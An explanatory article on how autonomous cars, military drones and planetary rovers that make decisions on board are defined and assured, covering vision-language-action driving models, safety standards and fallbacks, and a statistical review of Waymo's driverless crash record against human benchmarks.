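# Autonomous vehicles, weapons and spacecraft as agentic edge AI: how they are assured and how they fail

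## What an agentic edge device is, and why vehicles, weapons and spacecraft count

An agentic edge device is a machine that pursues goals by sensing, deciding and acting on its own hardware, with or without a network connection. Driverless taxis, planetary rovers and some military drones are examples, as is a robot vacuum cleaner that lifts obstacles out of its path. In computer networking, the "edge" is the outer part of a network, where devices interact with the physical world, and the "cloud" is the set of distant data centres at its core. "Agentic" is a newer word for AI systems that work through a task in many steps, unlike older systems that answered one question at a time. Cars, weapons and spacecraft are probably a small share of all agentic edge devices, but their errors can kill people or destroy an irreplaceable machine. Engineers and regulators therefore want assurance, meaning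 evidence and argument that give them good grounds for trusting these machines before they operate.

### Edge AI, agentic AI and the two together

In guidance that took effect on 15 July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, defined edge AI as AI that performs inference (runs a trained model) and makes decisions on or near the device where the data originates. Its examples include smartphones, medical diagnostic devices, drones and cars. Most of these are hybrids that process data locally and use the cloud for model updates or fallback support. The definition depends on where the decision is made, so a robotaxi that uploads its logs every night and downloads new maps is still an edge device if its onboard computer does the steering.

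*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic AI as a system that runs in a loop. It observes its environment, reasons about its goal and the current situation, acts, updates its memory and repeats until some condition ends the task. An object detector lacks this loop because it only receives an image and returns a list of objects, and another program or a person decides what to do about them.

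Much of the older edge AI consisted of models like object detectors. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Agentic AI and Agentification* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a collection of static models, each with one narrow task, and mentions drone swarms that follow fixed trajectories and cannot adapt when the mission changes. In the paper's account, agentic AI replaces this with a continuous cycle of perception, reasoning and action, in which large language models do the reasoning. It is unclear whether an edge device needs a language model to count as agentic.

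### Two ways of sorting the devices

Huq and Reyes of Trend Micro, a company that sells security products, give a more detailed scheme in *Agentic Edge AI*. They split every agentic edge device into five layers, partly so that they can list the attacks on each. The sensing layer collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other instruments, and filters out noise. An on-device decision layer, which they call edge cognition, interprets the data and chooses a response within milliseconds or seconds. The cloud layer does heavy work that can wait, such as retraining a model on data from a whole fleet. A learning layer sends the device improvements, usually as over-the-air updates, and the actuation layer turns decisions into motion through motors, brakes and steering. A driverless car can carry on if it loses the cloud layer mid-journey, but at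 motorway speed it cannot lose sensing, on-board decision or actuation for even a second.

Huq and Reyes also model the device as a Markov chain, a system that is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and whose next state depends only on the present one. Their states are idle, perception, edge processing, cloud assistance, action, learning and safety. The device usually moves from perception through edge processing to action and back again. If it leaves this path for the safety state, it usually returns to idle once its checks are complete. This suits a home robot better than a car. A car at speed has no idle state to fall back on, and what it should do next depends on its speed and on what happened over the last few seconds.

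Their six classes of device follow markets more than they follow danger:

| Class | Examples | Work that stays on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Smart home robots | Rolling companions, robot pets | Vision, mapping, obstacle avoidance |
| Autonomous vehicles | Robotaxis, trucks, delivery robots, drones | Perception, prediction and control, in loops under 100 milliseconds |
| Advanced wearables | Smartwatches, augmented-reality glasses, health rings | Analysis of heart rhythm and movement |
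| Smart security systems | Cameras, doorbells, security drones | Recognising people and vehicles, deciding whether to raise an alarm |
| Industrial robots and sensors | Warehouse vehicles, robot arms, maintenance sensors | Real-time control and safety loops |
| Defence and aerospace tools | Military drones, bomb-disposal robots, space rovers | Navigation, target recognition, recovery from faults |

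The table lists drones in three of its six rows and gives a health ring the same weight as a bomb-disposal robot. It describes what companies sell adequately, but it is little help in deciding how much evidence of safety to ask for.

The Canadian Centre sorts by technique instead, into eight categories: rule-based systems (A), search and planning (B), probabilistic reasoning that combines uncertain measurements (C), classic machine learning (D), computer vision (E), deep learning that does not generate content (F), generative AI and small language models (G), and reinforcement learning and autonomy (H). Category H covers AI agents that perceive, decide and act in a loop, and the Centre gives robotics, drones and autonomous vehicles as examples. It judges that this category faces the broadest range of risks, because these systems are exposed to physical tampering, deceptive inputs and compromised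 models, and the real-world consequences are immediate. The Centre gives no incident counts to support this expert judgement.

The categories overlap by design. A robotaxi belongs to B, C, E and H because it plans routes, fuses sensor readings, interprets images and acts in a loop. The Centre puts ordinary driver assistance in category F and advises carmakers to build in failsafes that return control to the human driver. A robotaxi might use the same neural network, but it has no driver to take over. The Canadian lists do not include spacecraft, although a rover that steers around rocks clearly meets the description of category H. Military drones appear under defence and national security in a separate list of sectors.

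### Why the decision has to happen on board

Companies also move AI to the edge to save bandwidth or to keep data in one place. Those reasons matter for a shop camera but hardly at all for a car, a weapon or a rover, which run AI on board because of delay, unreliable links and distance.

A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, and 100 milliseconds of computing raises the total to 78, which is tolerable. Waiting an extra 300 milliseconds for a remote server would add 9 metres more, which matters if there is a stationary lorry ahead. Stalled connections are a stronger objection to using a remote server. During a two-second stall, the car would travel 60 metres without a fresh decision, and no mobile network can guarantee that this will never happen.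 Huq and Reyes conclude that a well-designed device never depends on the cloud for an immediate, safety-critical decision, such as braking for an obstacle.

Losing the radio link is normal for military machines, because an opponent can jam it with noise and will choose the worst moment to do so. Huq and Reyes accordingly describe defence and aerospace devices as ones whose operators expect to lose communications. Al-Refai and colleagues provide some evidence of how a poor connection affects drones directed by language models, using α³-Bench, which tests such drones on simulated mobile networks. The leading models scored 0.95 or better for mission success and for compliance with safety rules in good conditions, but their robustness could fall by 30 to 40 per cent when the network deteriorated.

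The Canadian Centre warns that working offline can delay both software patches and oversight. The problem is worse for an armed drone, because the jamming that makes on-board decisions necessary also cuts off the person who was supposed to approve the shot.

Distance is the one reason for making decisions on board that better engineering cannot remove. Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes roughly 3 minutes at the closest approach and 22 at the farthest. If a controller spots a rock in a photograph, the command to avoid it takes as long to arrive as the photograph did. The total delay is 6 to 44 minutes, during which the rover must either deal with the rock by itself or stand still.

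### Does the label fit?

Huq and Reyes describe every agentic edge device as having an orchestrator, a reasoning engine that takes a broad goal from the user, breaks it into tasks and assigns them to specialised agents. They think it is "likely" to run a small language model. Most driving and flight software has no such component. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional driving system as a chain of separate modules for mapping, object detection, motion prediction and path planning, connected by hand-written interfaces. None of these modules processes language. If an orchestrator with a language model were strictly required, most of the vehicles and rovers in Trend Micro's own table would not qualify.

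An earlier Trend Micro article, which Huq and Reyes summarise, held that a truly agentic system must improve itself. For edge devices, Huq and Reyes call self-improvement an advantage, not a requirement. The looser definition is sensible, because people who have to vouch for a flight computer generally don't want it to change after they have tested it.

The Canadian Centre requires only that a system perceive, decide and act in a loop. This is broad enough to include a thermostat, which can be assured without a theory of agency. A thermostat has one variable and a fixed response, while a car or a rover chooses among many courses of action over time in pursuit of a goal. The boundary is soft, but the loop still seems the better test for questions of safety, because the danger to people comes from a machine's authority over physical movement with nobody in between, whether a language model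 or a 1990s planner makes the decision.

The two definitions have in any case been moving closer, because since about 2025 carmakers and their suppliers have begun to put language models into the driving loop. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in images and text and produces driving actions. Hu and colleagues write its general form as

$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$$

Here *x* is the input at time *t*. It includes camera images and the car's speed and steering angle, and may also include lidar points or a written instruction, such as to turn left at the next junction. *F* is a vision-language model with trained parameters *θ*. *H*, the action head, is a smaller component that converts the model's internal representation into an action *a*, often a list of points the car should pass through in the next few seconds.

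Hu and colleagues trace these models to dissatisfaction with earlier designs. In the modular chain, an error in perception grows as it passes through prediction and planning. Networks that map images straight to actions avoid the chain, but they are opaque and fragile in rare situations. Proponents hope that a language model will bring general knowledge of the world and explanations that people can read. Some designs use a single model for everything. Others pair a slow language model that gives advice with a fast conventional planner that computes the path and can enforce physical limits. These dual-system designs come closest to Trend Micro's picture of an orchestrator with helpers.

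Generating language slows a driving model's planning. *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model that writes about 40 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before it plans six seconds of driving. One pass takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation-class graphics card, just under the 100 milliseconds that the paper gives as the usual limit. The reasoning text takes up 70 of those milliseconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 2.1 metres. The model stays within the limit only because a separate decoder draws the path. When the model generated the path token by token as well, a pass took 312 milliseconds, during which the same car would travel more than 9 metres.

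The benefit of the 70 milliseconds is less clear. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model left the drivable area in 11 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent for a version that planned without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so that difference may be noise. The distance between events for which the car was to blame hardly changed. A test vehicle also drove through city traffic without human intervention, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about rare events.

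The model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how it drives. In one case, the text correctly called for the car to stop at a stop sign and then move off, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. Cao and colleagues then refined the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. When they rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, its grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the agreement between text and motion fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised the agreement to 0.85, though an investigator could still find reasoning in the log that doesn't match what the car did.

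Size is the other obstacle. NVIDIA's public version, Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion parameters and needs at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. NVIDIA suggests that developers distil it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. Its successor has 32 billion parameters and the same purpose, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. The model in the car will therefore often differ from the one in the published tests and will need to be tested separately.

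XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has gone furthest in bringing VLAs to ordinary customers. It began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA system on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). Some weeks earlier, its robotaxi with the same system had received permission for tests in Guangzhou with nobody at the wheel, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported in *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). The company says that the new version retains 30 seconds of driving history and predicts other road users' behaviour 6 seconds ahead. In November XPeng presented a method for running the model in real time on an older NVIDIA chip, according to Sia's *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (2026). XPeng says the system responds in under 80 milliseconds because its design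 drops the step that translates the scene into language, according to techAU's *XPENG’s first mass-produced Level 4 Robotaxi rolls off the production line*. If XPeng's account is right, one of the most widely deployed VLAs is derived from a language model but uses no words between camera and steering, so it satisfies the Canadian test easily and Trend Micro's only by a generous reading.

### A car meets fog

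Engineers had a vocabulary for assurance long before any of these models existed, and one example can illustrate most of it. A car with a passenger in the back and nobody in the driver's seat is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second when it enters fog, where its sensors can detect the road only 50 metres ahead. The hardware and software that do all the driving are called its automated driving system.

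A *hazard* is a circumstance that can lead to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, insist that hazards lie in a system's environment. In fog, the car needs 78 metres to stop but can perceive only 50. At just under 24 metres per second, the same software could stop it in time, so nobody can find the hazard by inspecting the code alone. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Al-Refai and colleagues cite the common engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which leaves open who decides what is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby note that civil aviation requires some failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of a type.

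Every part of the car works, but its design is inadequate for the fog. Protection against this kind of hazard is called *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. *Functional safety* deals with faults in electronics and software, such as a failed camera circuit. A manufacturer can do excellent work on functional safety and still produce a car that cannot handle the fog.

The usual defence is to declare in advance the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which the designers built it. This car's ODD might require 150 metres of visibility. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, the international standard on SOTIF, also requires the system to detect when it has left its domain and trigger a safe fallback. This is hard in fog, because visibility declines gradually and the fog impairs the instruments that measure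 it.

Once the car has detected the fog, it should move to a *minimal risk condition*, the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue. Some risk remains: a stop on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but a stop in the middle lane, with lorries coming up behind in the same fog, may be worse than driving on slowly. A *fail-safe* system shuts down when a fault occurs, which is right for an industrial press, whereas a *fail-operational* system keeps performing its safety function after the fault. If the main computer fails in the fog, a fail-operational car can still steer to the shoulder, but this requires a second computer, a second power supply and a second way to brake. These duplicates help only if they do not share a weakness, because a *common-cause failure*, one defect or event that disables many units at once, can disable both computers, or every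 car of the same model in the same fog bank.

Someone then has to make a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. For a car, one claim might be that it always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can perceive. The evidence for that claim would include track tests in artificial fog, simulations, measurements of brake performance and an analysis of how the visibility estimate goes wrong. A reader can challenge any step in the argument, for instance by asking whether artificial fog scatters laser light as real fog does.

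Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process for building such arguments into eight steps, from describing the environment, through hazard analysis and safety requirements, to verifying that the finished product meets its specification and making the overall case. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. The failures came earlier, when engineers missed a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement. Their main example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where nobody had dealt properly with the danger of one faulty sensor. By that record, a car in fog is in more danger if its designers never considered fog at dusk with an unlit lorry ahead than if its code has a bug. Machine learning adds a verification problem for the makers of a VLA-driven car, because verification in aviation depends on knowing how the software behaves in every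 circumstance, and this knowledge is seldom available for a learned component.

Assurance differs from *certification*, which is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its rules. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. A car may have a thorough safety case but no certificate, because its country doesn't issue them for driverless cars. Another car may be certified without evidence that it drives safely in fog, because the people who wrote the rules never considered fog.

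Human supervision has two standard forms. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each critical action. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can veto. If a remote operator must approve the car's plan to leave the motorway and needs two seconds to understand the scene, the car travels 60 metres at its original speed in that time, which is farther than it could perceive when it sent the request. If she is on the loop instead, she still needs two seconds before she can object, and the manoeuvre may be over by then. The distinction matters most for weapons. An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A weapon that needs a person's approval at the moment of engagement is therefore outside that class, but one that a person only watches and can veto may still belong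 to it.

### No undo

Designers of software agents have easy ways to correct errors. Al-Refai and colleagues describe Grid-Agent, an experimental system for electricity networks, which tests a proposed repair in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy where mistakes do no harm), has a second agent check it, and can roll it back before accepting it. They also describe agents on supercomputers that pair each action with a step that reverses it and keep a log, so the system can return to an earlier safe state. An agent that edits files can try again after a failure or stop and ask its user.

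The car in the fog cannot use a log to return to where it was before it entered the fog bank. If it brakes too late, it may not get a second attempt, and any second attempt would start from a different place and speed. Waiting for approval also changes its situation, because the car keeps moving while it waits. Waiting is harder still for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, and a missile in flight may be impossible to recall. Rovers are a partial exception, because a rover on level ground can stand still for a day while people on Earth discuss a photograph, and it loses only time. But if a wheel sinks into soft sand, it may never come out.

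Repair afterwards is often impossible, so protection has to be in place beforehand and work without the component it protects against. The Canadian Centre tells operators to find every point where AI interacts with physical equipment, work out the worst outcome there and confirm that a safe fallback exists that does not rely on the AI. Shutdown controls should not depend on the AI either. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that any component engineers cannot strongly assure have a *guard*, a simpler component that checks its behaviour while it runs. For the car, this could be a small program that caps the speed according to measured visibility, whatever the neural network outputs. *Run-time assurance* extends this idea with a trusted monitor that takes over from an untrusted controller before it crosses a safety limit.

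A guard reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Al-Refai and colleagues find that designers of cars, robots and drones increasingly place an unverified language or vision-language model above a verified low-level safety filter. The designers rarely establish how often the model proposes unsafe actions, how well the filter works in conditions unlike those it was tested in, or whether any safe action remains when both layers are uncertain. Al-Refai and colleagues propose giving such a planner control in stages and withdrawing that control as soon as the planner leaves the conditions for which there is evidence to support its use. In the fog example, the speed cap depends on an accurate estimate of visibility. If the estimate is 150 metres when the true visibility is 50, the guard will let the car continue at full speed.

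## Waymo's driverless taxis: the safety case and the crash record

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It began in 2009 as a Google project and opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS is a research body that American car insurers fund.

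Before a company like Waymo removes the human driver, it has no driverless crashes to count, so it must argue from engineering, tests and simulation that the remaining risk is acceptable. Once its driverless cars have driven far enough, anyone with the right data can compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

### Four standards and the hazards they address

ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety for road vehicles, deals with faults, such as a short circuit that makes the steering motor pull to the left. Engineers rate the resulting hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. A sudden pull at motorway speed would normally be rated D, which requires the most rigorous design and testing.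 The rating for control fits a driverless taxi poorly because nobody aboard can take the wheel, so faults that an alert driver would make harmless receive a higher level.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that remain when every part works, such as a white lorry that a camera cannot pick out against a low sun. As Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Verification concentrates on scenarios known to be unsafe, while validation looks for unsafe ones that nobody has thought of yet, for instance by varying thousands of simulated scenes. For the lorry, a tester would look for the triggering condition, which is the combination of sun angle, paint and background that makes the camera miss it. Engineers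 could then retrain the detector, rely more on radar, or take low sun out of the operational design domain. Knowing when to stop looking is much harder, because the number of undiscovered scenarios is unknown.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a newer specification for the AI components. A typical hazard is a pedestrian detector trained on very few pictures of people in wheelchairs. If wheelchair users make up 0.5 per cent of the people in the test images, the detector can miss all of them and still find 99.5 per cent of pedestrians. Hodge and colleagues therefore criticise validation by such averages. They report that PAS 8800 requires developers to generate artificial edge cases that expose gaps in the data and the model. The specification sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them.

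UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case as a whole, including hazards that can arise when no component has failed and the car perceives everything correctly. For example, a passenger may get out and leave a door open on the traffic side, with no driver to close it. The standard gives developers a long list of such matters to cover and requires an argument and evidence. It does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of test miles, so two companies can both follow it and accept different amounts of risk.

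### Waymo's case for launching

Waymo's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a principle that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also describes as central to ISO 26262 and SOTIF. The phrase implies that some risk will remain. It is undefined until someone sets acceptance criteria, which, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains, define the level of risk that counts as unreasonable.

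Waymo (2023) divides the hazards in its safety case into three categories. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its systems, such as a sensor mount that works loose. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as edging into a junction too early. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi business, and would include an open door. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets acceptance criteria for behavioural hazards along several dimensions, including the severity of the possible outcome and whether the car created the danger or had to respond to someone else's mistake. Separating these dimensions is useful because a car with a low overall crash rate could still often force other people to swerve.

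Because a structured argument can still be a bad one, Waymo added a Case Credibility Assessment, which examines whether the evidence and reasoning deserve trust. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the method as treating safety first as a property that emerges from the design, then as an acceptable prediction, and then as confidence that grows with experience.

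*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all at Waymo, describes the prediction at launch as an assessment of the residual risk of a particular new deployment. Waymo uses twelve criteria for this assessment. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the criteria together help ensure that the system meets its stated requirements, performs well for the intended use and place, and keeps known risks down, and that monitoring is ready to catch new risks.

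Part of the evidence comes from collision-avoidance tests, which compare Waymo's software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. After launch, monitoring shows whether the cars achieve the performance that justified their approval.

Waymo (2025) claims to have described its safety process in more detail than any other company in the industry. That may well be true, but it has published its method and kept most of the evidence for any particular launch private. Waymo also sets the criteria and decides when it has met them. Some of the newest regulations require developers to submit a safety case to an authority, so at least someone outside the company reads it.

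### How many miles would be enough

A sceptic might prefer to ignore the paperwork and drive the cars until the numbers are convincing. For deaths, this takes too long. If fatal events occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

$$P(0) = e^{-rn}$$

To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no more dangerous than *r*, its clean record must be one that a fleet with rate *r* would achieve at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

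$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million.

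All this would show only that the fleet is no worse than people. Suppose it is really 20 per cent better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and the company wants to demonstrate the difference. The uncertainty in a measured rate *λ* is roughly √(*λ*/*n*), and at 95 per cent confidence the gap *Δ* between the two rates has to be at least 1.645 times as large:

$$n \approx \lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

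With *λ* = 0.872 and *Δ* = 0.218 per 100 million miles, *n* is about 5 billion miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to its June safety update (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, 5 billion miles would take about 24 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. The same calculation gives larger totals for aircraft, where regulators tolerate much lower failure rates.

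More common outcomes require far fewer miles. The human rates for deaths, injuries and crashes in the table are RAND's national figures, as reproduced in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments are Waymo's benchmarks for the cities where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
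|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 21 | 14 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 161 | 1.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

No large fleet avoids every crash, so the last column is a guide to scale, not a test any fleet will pass. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, proposed counting crashes. He argued that they would be more common than deaths, because seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from killing anyone, and that a hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year. Thomas (2016), in a message with the same title, added that this works only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

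Bishop's proposal also assumes that roughly the same share of crashes is fatal whether software or a person is driving. A driverless car that avoided nearly all minor bumps but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while travelling at 45 miles an hour would have a low crash rate but a high death rate. Counting injuries and airbag deployments is a compromise, since they are common enough to measure and closer to what people fear than minor crashes are.

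### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's Safety Impact page. They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The total is close to the formula's 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough evidence only for a fleet with no deaths.

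Waymo estimates how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance by using police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward, because the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order, regardless of who was at fault.

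| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Fewer crashes than expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 55 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 357 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 841 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply, about 3, 80 and 183. They are a little too narrow because they treat the human benchmark as exact. The top row has the highest percentage but the weakest statistical support. Two more serious crashes would lower its figure from 95 per cent to 91, whereas two more injury crashes would barely change the figure in the bottom row.

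Waymo counts the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi that collides with a private car adds one crashed vehicle to the fleet's total, so the figure to compare with is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would overstate the robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

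Waymo's safety benefit varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against a benchmark of 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. The reduction was only 48 per cent for front-to-rear collisions (88 against 169), which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Even a careful driver has limited ways to avoid being hit from behind.

An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found similar results when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at junctions than human benchmarks, as eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported.

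### An outside count

The most useful independent check comes from IIHS. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes in federal reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report almost any incident, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The team therefore asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's prominent branding. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent.

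That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). For crashes with nonfatal injuries it was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often. Other vehicles ran into them from behind 40 per cent less often, but the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

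Some results from smaller samples are less favourable to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate only 35 per cent below that of human drivers in San Francisco, and slightly above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. Crashes with cyclists were 19 per cent more frequent than for human drivers, but almost nothing can be concluded from that figure because it is based on three crashes and its interval runs from 62 per cent fewer to nearly four times as many. Waymo later counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected.

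Both teams find that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers, but their human benchmarks differ widely. For injury crashes in Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.33 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 1.95. The correction for unreported crashes explains this difference almost exactly, since 1.33 / 0.68 = 1.96. In San Francisco the two figures are 1.27 and 6.71, and the same correction raises the lower one only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work, while the IIHS benchmark averages over the wider urban area. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, but its reported 90 per cent reduction for San Francisco depends heavily on a model of where crashes happen.

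A harsh test compares Waymo's latest injury rate with the IIHS human rate, without weighting or correction. In San Francisco, the comparison is 0.67 against 1.27, a reduction of 47 per cent. For all cities together, it is 0.67 against 1.49, a reduction of 55 per cent. The periods and the mix of cities differ, so these reductions are rough and probably too low, but even so they would be large for a road-safety measure.

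### Objections to the comparison

Waymo produced the largest studies, chose the benchmark and alone knows how far its cars have driven. Its method has been peer reviewed, and it publishes the identification numbers of the federal crash reports so that others can reconstruct its figures. The IIHS study is more independent, but not fully, because it also had to use Waymo's mileage figures, which no national rule requires operators to disclose. An error in the mileage would affect both Waymo's studies and the IIHS study, but Waymo would need to have overstated it more than fivefold to erase the difference in injury crashes.

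*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort the federal reports from all operators by crash type. The shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one car turns across another's path were roughly a fifth to a half as large among driverless crashes as among human ones. This fits Waymo's results by crash type, although most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. Jang also shows that it matters who writes the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the operator's written account in only 7.

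Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its taxis change existing traffic. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate and warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a deployment safe.

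The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested part of this objection using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results. Property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for the general driving population, and bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with latest-generation vehicles with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Newer equipment on human-driven cars therefore closes very little of the gap. Sober, attentive drivers would be a more demanding comparison, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

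The correction for unreported human crashes could be too large, since it is a national estimate and reporting varies between cities. Removing it lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 74 per cent. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 per cent, and Waymo applies no such correction to that figure.

A more serious complication is that nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that, among crashes above a threshold of severity, someone was injured in 66 per cent of the crashes of human-driven cars and 28 per cent of those of driverless cars, but the driverless figure rises to 44 per cent when the car had a passenger. Occupancy thus accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity. Having nobody in the car to hurt is still a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point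 out, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it. The results for airbag deployments in any vehicle are less open to this objection, because a deployment counts whether or not anyone is hurt.

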